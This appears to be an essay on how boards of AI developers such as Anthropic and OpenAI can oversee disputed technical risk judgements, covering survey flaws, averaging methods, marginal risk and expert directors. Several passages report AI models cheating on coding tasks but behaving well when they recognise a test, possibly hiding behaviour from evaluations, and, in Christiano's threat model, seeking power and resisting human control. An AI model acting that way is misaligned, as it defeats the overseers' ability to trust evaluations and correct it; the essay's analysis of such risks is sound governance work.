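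Defenders of Anthropic and OpenAI can also argue that open disagreement is a sign of a healthy safety culture. Wells Fargo employees who knew about the fake accounts mostly kept quiet or complained to a hotline, and for years the bank's directors thought all was well. If researchers at an AI developer argue openly about whether to stop training, its directors at least have a chance to hear them.

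However, employees who voice worry in public are not always dissenting. According to Mills, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September 2026 that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who had been calling for the industry to slow down. Agreeing with the chief executive takes little courage, so a board would have better evidence of a healthy culture if an employee had publicly opposed a release that Amodei wanted and had kept both their job and their influence.

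Leaks are also an ambiguous sign. An employee may talk to a journalist because the company tolerates dissent, or because the people in charge have stopped listening. Directors can tell which by asking for the ten most serious internal objections of the past year, then finding out what changed as a result and where the people who raised them work now. If nothing changed and half of those people have left, being free to object made little difference.

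Outside assessors would help because they do not share the staff's friendships or beliefs about the company. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers have independent auditors who are "isolated from peer pressure dynamics". This may be harder to achieve at a company whose staff believe in its mission than at one where they work mainly for the money. Challenging a safety decision at Anthropic may seem to question colleagues' character in a way that challenging a sales target does not. The assessors should report directly to the board and interview people whom the managers did not choose. They should also include someone who understands the work, because a sincere and confident team can run a weak test without realising it.

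## When the risk judgement is itself technical and disputed

A board may hear from an outside assessor that a safety test was weak and from the company's own specialists that it was sound, with both sides competent and sincere. This is the hardest situation for advocates of process oversight, because directors can confirm that everyone followed the process and still have no obvious way to tell who is right.

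### Agreement on the answer and disputes about the method

On many technical questions, directors can safely rely on experts whose reasoning they do not understand, because other specialists can test the experts' claims. If someone claims that a certain prompt gets past a model's filters, another specialist can try the prompt. When Astra found two unknown software flaws, specialists could confirm them by checking whether an attacker could use them. In a sound process, the right people make the check and the board receives their answer unaltered. The answer may still be wrong, but a more technical board would probably have received the same one.

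In a disputed case, specialists disagree about what the same results can show. They often disagree about whether a test reveals everything a model can do. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wanted to know whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of only 16 people, which METR later criticised.

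According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer an employee could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 participants did not choose it at first. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

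A generalist could have found the worst of these faults, since an answer that covers everything from 0% to 49% cannot show that a risk is very low. But METR also disputed whether Anthropic had asked the right question. If AI ran all the experiments and people chose only the general direction of research, progress could become dangerously fast even if AI had not replaced the researchers. A director would need to know how AI research works to judge that objection.

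In February Anthropic said that ruling out its threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like", according to its log of changes to its safety policy. The company has since revised the definition of the threshold twice.

By August Anthropic also had a more precise measure, based on how many difficult problems from its past research a model could diagnose. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that an unreleased model scored 62.8%, and that Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Any director can compare the two numbers, but specialists could reasonably disagree about whether 85% is the right threshold.

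Another dispute is whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward above all else. The model then cheated more often on a set of coding tasks. When testers presented the same tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, often reasoning that it was being tested for honesty. The experiment shows that a model can behave well because it recognises a test. However, Anthropic made this model cheat on purpose, so the experiment does not show that its ordinary models cheat in the same way.

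Suppose specialists think there is a 10% chance that a new model has dangerous aims, and that harmless models always pass the tests. If the tests would catch a dangerous model nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If a dangerous model would usually recognise the tests and be caught only one time in ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%. Anthropic believes that models' awareness of tests only partly weakens the evidence. Mowshowitz thinks it could weaken the evidence much more, especially if the model is dangerous. Repeating the tests would not settle the disagreement, because both sides would expect another clean result.

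The final rating can hide how much specialists disagree. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing its recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". After reading the same 186 pages, Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium", though he noted that these words have no strict definitions. A director who hears that a risk is "low" cannot tell whether that means one chance in 20 or one in 10,000.

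### Two teams and a 5% limit

Numbers make a disagreement easier to see, but they do not resolve it. Suppose a company's policy allows a release only if the estimated chance of serious harm is below 5%. One team estimates 2% and another estimates 10%. The policy requires staff to combine the estimates but does not specify how.

| Method | Combined estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6% | Release blocked |
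| Geometric mean | About 4.5% | Release allowed |
| Weighted mean, with two thirds of the weight on the first team | About 4.7% | Release allowed |
| Highest estimate | 10% | Release blocked |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. For the geometric mean, staff multiply the two estimates and take the square root:

√(0.02 × 0.10) ≈ 0.045

Both means are reasonable. The arithmetic mean is the right choice if each team is equally likely to be correct, because half of 2% plus half of 10% is 6%. People who combine forecasts often prefer a geometric mean, usually of the odds, which here also gives about 4.5%. If new evidence changes both teams' odds by the same factor, the geometric mean of the odds is the same whether staff combine the estimates before or after accounting for it.

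But a geometric mean gives a lot of influence to a team that is very confident of safety. If the first team had said 0.01%, the geometric mean would have fallen to about 0.3%, while the arithmetic mean would have stayed just above 5%.

In this example, staff ran every test, both teams reported on time, and the board received the combined figure with a clear explanation of the 5% limit. An auditor would find that everyone had followed the procedure. Yet the outcome depended on the choice of average, which an analyst may have made in a spreadsheet without telling anyone. An analyst who had already seen the two estimates could also have known which average would allow the release.

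Directors can remove that temptation by choosing the method in advance. They could require that the arithmetic mean of the teams' estimates fall below the limit or, more cautiously, that every team's estimate does. They would still not know why the teams disagree.

Suppose both teams think the chance of serious harm is 1% if the tests showed the model's real behaviour and 21% if the model hid it. The first team thinks there is a 5% chance that the model hid its behaviour, and the second team thinks there is a 45% chance:

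First team: (0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 21%) = 2%

Second team: (0.55 × 1%) + (0.45 × 21%) = 10%

The teams disagree only about the chance that the model hid its behaviour, and the release meets the 5% limit only if that chance is below 20%. A generalist can follow this arithmetic, and it is much more useful to a board than an average. Directors can ask what experiment would help settle the question and delay the release until someone has run it. But if no experiment settles it in time, someone has to judge whether 5% or 45% is closer to the truth, and directors cannot do that by examining the procedure.

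### What Anthropic's board approves

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve a risk report, instead of leaving it to management, when "marginal risk analysis" plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. In such an analysis, the company argues that its models add relatively little to the risks that other developers' models already create.

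GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* defines marginal risk as a difference from some baseline and absolute risk as the total. The choice of baseline can completely change the marginal risk. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models that together create a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and an attacker who is refused by one can use another. Each company adds almost nothing if the baseline includes the other four models, but the five together add ten percentage points if the baseline includes none of them. Every board could honestly approve its own company's report without any board having considered whether 10% was acceptable.

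A director who votes for such a report accepts that competitors' models are about as dangerous as Anthropic's, that their safeguards are no better, and that competitors are likely to continue even if Anthropic stops. The director also accepts that the benefits justify the remaining danger.

The claims about models and safeguards are technical, and even Anthropic's specialists may lack the evidence, because rivals do not publish everything about their strongest models. GovAI considers marginal risk generally easier to measure than absolute risk, but a comparison with competitors requires information about them. In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to know how its rivals compare. Whether rivals would continue without Anthropic is a question about business and politics, which an experienced executive may judge as well as an engineer could.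 The board is entitled to decide whether the benefits justify the danger, which is a question of values.

Anthropic's policy gives directors some help. If the company considers the industry's total risk high and justifies its decision partly by marginal risk, it must compare itself with its competitors in the report and explain how the comparison affected the assessment. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. A generalist can check that the report covers these points and compare its claims about public warnings with what the company has published.

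Management has considerable control over whether the directors vote. Williams and Freund described the rule in version 3.0 as covering decisions based "partly" on marginal risk, but the current text requires the marginal-risk argument to play a major role. If management rates the absolute risk as low, it has little need to mention competitors, so the board may never get a vote. Whether the board votes can therefore depend on the same disputed technical judgement that its approval is supposed to check.

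Directors may also have to vote before they have a second opinion. When Anthropic commissions a full external review, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report, but does not promise this. The trust has been able to demand an outside review itself since April 2026, but The Next Web pointed out that it had not done so for the August report.

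Approval by two bodies is also a weaker check than it sounds, because both read the same report. One trustee, Ben Bernanke, led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, as Anthropic noted when he joined. He has long experience of making decisions while experts disagree, but at the Federal Reserve he was an expert in the subject himself.

The rule is still worth having because managers must write down their argument and persuade people who did not make it. But directors and trustees can judge that argument properly only if they have some way to tell whether its technical claims are true.

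### Choosing between experts as a novice

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in a 2001 paper, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* He imagined a novice who hears two experts disagree and does not know enough to judge the subject directly. He thought the novice could sometimes have good reason to trust one expert over the other, and identified five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

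| Evidence | What the novice looks for | Value inside an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Who answers the other's objections | Fairly good |
| Other experts' opinions | How many agree with each side | Poor, unless they are independent |
| Appraisals of the experts | Qualifications and reputation | Poor |
| Interests and biases | Who gains if others believe them | Good when someone argues against their own interest |
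| Track records | Who has been right before | Poor now, but the company can improve it |

Goldman thought a novice who couldn't follow the experts' whole argument could still look for indirect signs of who had the better case, such as whether one expert could rebut the other's evidence. A director may not understand why the 2% team trusts its tests, but can notice that the team never replied when the other team said the model might recognise the tests. This check works even if the experts share an employer, but a fluent speaker may seem to win an argument while being wrong.

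Counting opinions works only if people form them independently. Suppose two experts are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they reach the same answer independently, they are right about 94% of the time, but if one copies the other, they are right only 80% of the time. Colleagues at an AI developer often use the same tests, read the same internal messages and learn their methods from each other, so agreement among ten of them may be little better evidence than one person's opinion.

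Qualifications are not much help either. Both teams may have excellent degrees, and the management whose plans they are assessing appointed them.

Interests are more informative, but mainly when a warning goes against them. A warning that could cost the researcher money is more credible, though it may still be wrong. People can also have a professional interest in being the one who saw the danger, or in a bigger budget for safety research.

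Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, because someone who cannot follow an expert's reasoning can often check a prediction later. For example, people who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. But a run of safe releases is only weak evidence about which of the two teams is right. If the chance of serious harm were 2% per release, ten releases would pass without harm about 82% of the time. If it were 10%, that figure would be about 35%. Ten safe releases would therefore favour the first team by only about 2.3 to 1.

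A company can build track records faster by asking its experts for smaller predictions, such as how many ways outsiders will find around a filter in its first month. This still takes time. If one team's predictions are right 90% of the time and another's 70%, the worse team still has about a one-in-three chance of matching or beating the better team's score after five predictions each.

Companies can also learn from past warnings. After Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered several questions, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the danger. If someone had, the board would have good reason to listen to that person next time.

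### Second opinions, the burden of proof and written dissents

Defenders of process oversight can reply that a good process would include ways to handle disagreement, most obviously an independent second opinion. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and METR each reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic reported that both reviewers endorsed its assessment of the risk level but raised doubts about some of the evidence and arguments.

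In its review of the February 2026 report, METR rated the reasoning and the information provided for each main claim, then said separately whether it agreed. A board could use this separation, which let METR agree that the risk from automated research was very low while still criticising Anthropic's evidence.

METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It was reassured partly by its own tests, and partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The evidence from public use did not exist before the release, so if Anthropic's directors had asked for a second opinion in time to stop the release, the answer could have been different.

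When a second opinion contradicts the first, the directors again have to choose between experts. A third opinion may not settle the matter. If a third team in the earlier example estimated 4%, the mean of the three estimates would be 5.3%, which blocks the release, but the median would be 4%, which allows it.

A board can avoid choosing between experts by putting the burden of proof on those who want to release the model. If competent specialists dispute the case for safety, the company delays release until the model's supporters have answered their objections. This rule is sensible when a mistake could be irreversible.

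Anthropic recommends a similar standard for the whole industry, under which developers would have to make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause a catastrophe. Its own commitment is conditional. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors in developing a highly capable model, it promises to delay its work until it has such an argument. It also promises to delay if all the competitors developing such models have strong safeguards that Anthropic has not matched.

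Putting the burden of proof on those who want to release can block many safe releases. If five independent teams can each block a release, and each wrongly objects to 10% of safe releases, at least one will object to about 41% of them. A board that gives every team a veto will soon look for reasons to discount some objections, and deciding which objections are competent is a technical judgement. The directors would also have to decide what counts as proof. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

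Written dissents require far fewer resources. Each team could give the board two pages that managers may answer but not edit. The team would state the assumption it rejects, the result that would change its mind, and a prediction that the directors can check later. In the two-team example, the board would then have seen the disagreement over hidden behaviour instead of an average.

Directors would still have to make sure someone responds to the dissent. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections in several places in its August report but left its conclusions unchanged. A director can ask whether an objection changed any conclusion and, if not, why not. Judging the reply may require technical knowledge, but if the team has no reply, the director has at least found a weakness.

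### Paul Christiano's appointment

The OpenAI Foundation chose another solution in September 2026, when it put Paul Christiano on its board and its Safety and Security Committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that he saw a meaningful risk that rapid AI progress would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly and hoped to give the committee expertise at a critical moment.

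Christiano's concern begins with AI systems that do AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might fully automate such research within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. He argued that the first six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers also train AI agents to obtain as much reward as they can, which he thought could lead the agents to seek power, resist human control and hide evidence of what they had done.

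Christiano estimated the risk of such a catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant 4% a year would total only about 11.5% over three years, so he apparently expected the yearly risk to rise. He stressed that the figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise or stable model. They also concern what may happen in the world, not the effect of releasing a particular AI model. A board would therefore be wrong to conclude that its next model is safe enough because his 4% falls below a 5% release limit.

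Unlike Goldman's novice, Christiano can read the original test records, propose an experiment that would separate the 2% team from the 10% team, and recognise an evasive answer. But he also has strong views in the dispute, and other directors who lack his knowledge must decide how far to trust those views. It helps that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist who can challenge him.

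Christiano asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify, and said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising its safety practices. His appointment is good evidence that OpenAI's foundation saw value in technical oversight. There is no public evidence yet of whether his appointment has changed a release decision.

### Whether expert directors reduce risk

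Expert directors may not make a company more cautious. In a 2014 study, Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson found that US banks with more financial expertise among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better than others before the crisis and considerably worse during it.

The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had chosen experts who would approve whatever they wanted. The results fit a more benign explanation, that directors who understood the risks supported taking them because shareholders stood to gain. That should worry an AI developer, because an expert who fully understands a dangerous model may still want to release it.

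Uncertainty may make expertise less useful. Juan Almandoz and András Tilcsik studied small US banks and found that those with a larger share of bankers on the board were more likely to fail when they faced more uncertainty, such as during rapid growth. They suggested that experts can become overconfident, cling to familiar ideas and challenge each other too little. A frontier AI developer faces more uncertainty than almost any local bank, so a board full of people who trained in the same few laboratories could have similar problems.

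Expert directors may also favour their employers' interests. Burak Güner, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate found that companies obtained more outside finance after commercial bankers joined their boards, but that the money tended to go to companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities. This financing may have served the banks better than the shareholders. AI experts with ties to the industry could have similar conflicts of interest.

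Other studies are more favourable to board expertise. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum examined Germany's 29 largest banks and found that those whose supervisory boards had less financial and managerial experience suffered larger losses in the financial crisis. Many of the least experienced boards belonged to state-owned banks, which differed from private banks in other ways. Cong Wang, Fei Xie and Min Zhu found that US companies manipulated their earnings less when independent directors with experience of the industry sat on the audit committee. Industry experience is closer to what an AI developer's board needs, since these directors could presumably recognise figures that did not make sense.

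None of these studies can fully separate the effect of expertise from companies' reasons for choosing expert directors. A bank that planned to take complicated risks may have recruited people who understood them. The studies also measured financial results rather than harm to the public. But they suggest that expertise helps directors understand what a company is doing, while the directors' aims determine how they use that understanding. Unlike Anthropic's balancing duty, OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions gives its committee some protection from the problem Minton and her colleagues found.

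### The minimum a board must understand

The strong version of the argument, that directors need no technical understanding, fails when the risk judgement is disputed. A director who cannot explain why two teams disagree cannot tell whether the company has resolved the dispute or only averaged their estimates.

Each director therefore needs to know in general terms what a test of a model can and cannot establish. They should be able to name the main assumption behind a proposed release, explain what could happen if it is wrong, and recognise when a result depends on a choice of method, such as which average to use. Most capable executives could probably learn this in a few days, though they would need regular updates. The chair could check this understanding before a vote by asking two directors, chosen at random, to explain the position of the team most worried about the release, and then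 asking that team whether the directors had got it right.

That much understanding would let a director see that the decision depends on whether a model hid its behaviour, but not judge whether the chance that it did is 5% or 45%. The board also needs people who can examine the evidence directly and who answer to the board instead of management. Two expert directors would be safer than one, because nobody else on the board could challenge a single expert. They would need paid staff, access to the original records and enough time to use both. A board that could not recruit such directors could hire independent specialists, but its members would still have to know enough to choose them well and notice when their advice went beyond their evidence.

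If the experts still disagree on the day of the vote, the directors must decide how much uncertain danger to impose on the public, and they should do so openly. Approving the release because the geometric mean is 4.5% means deciding to go ahead even though one competent team put the chance of serious harm at twice the company's limit. The minutes should record that decision and the directors' reasons.
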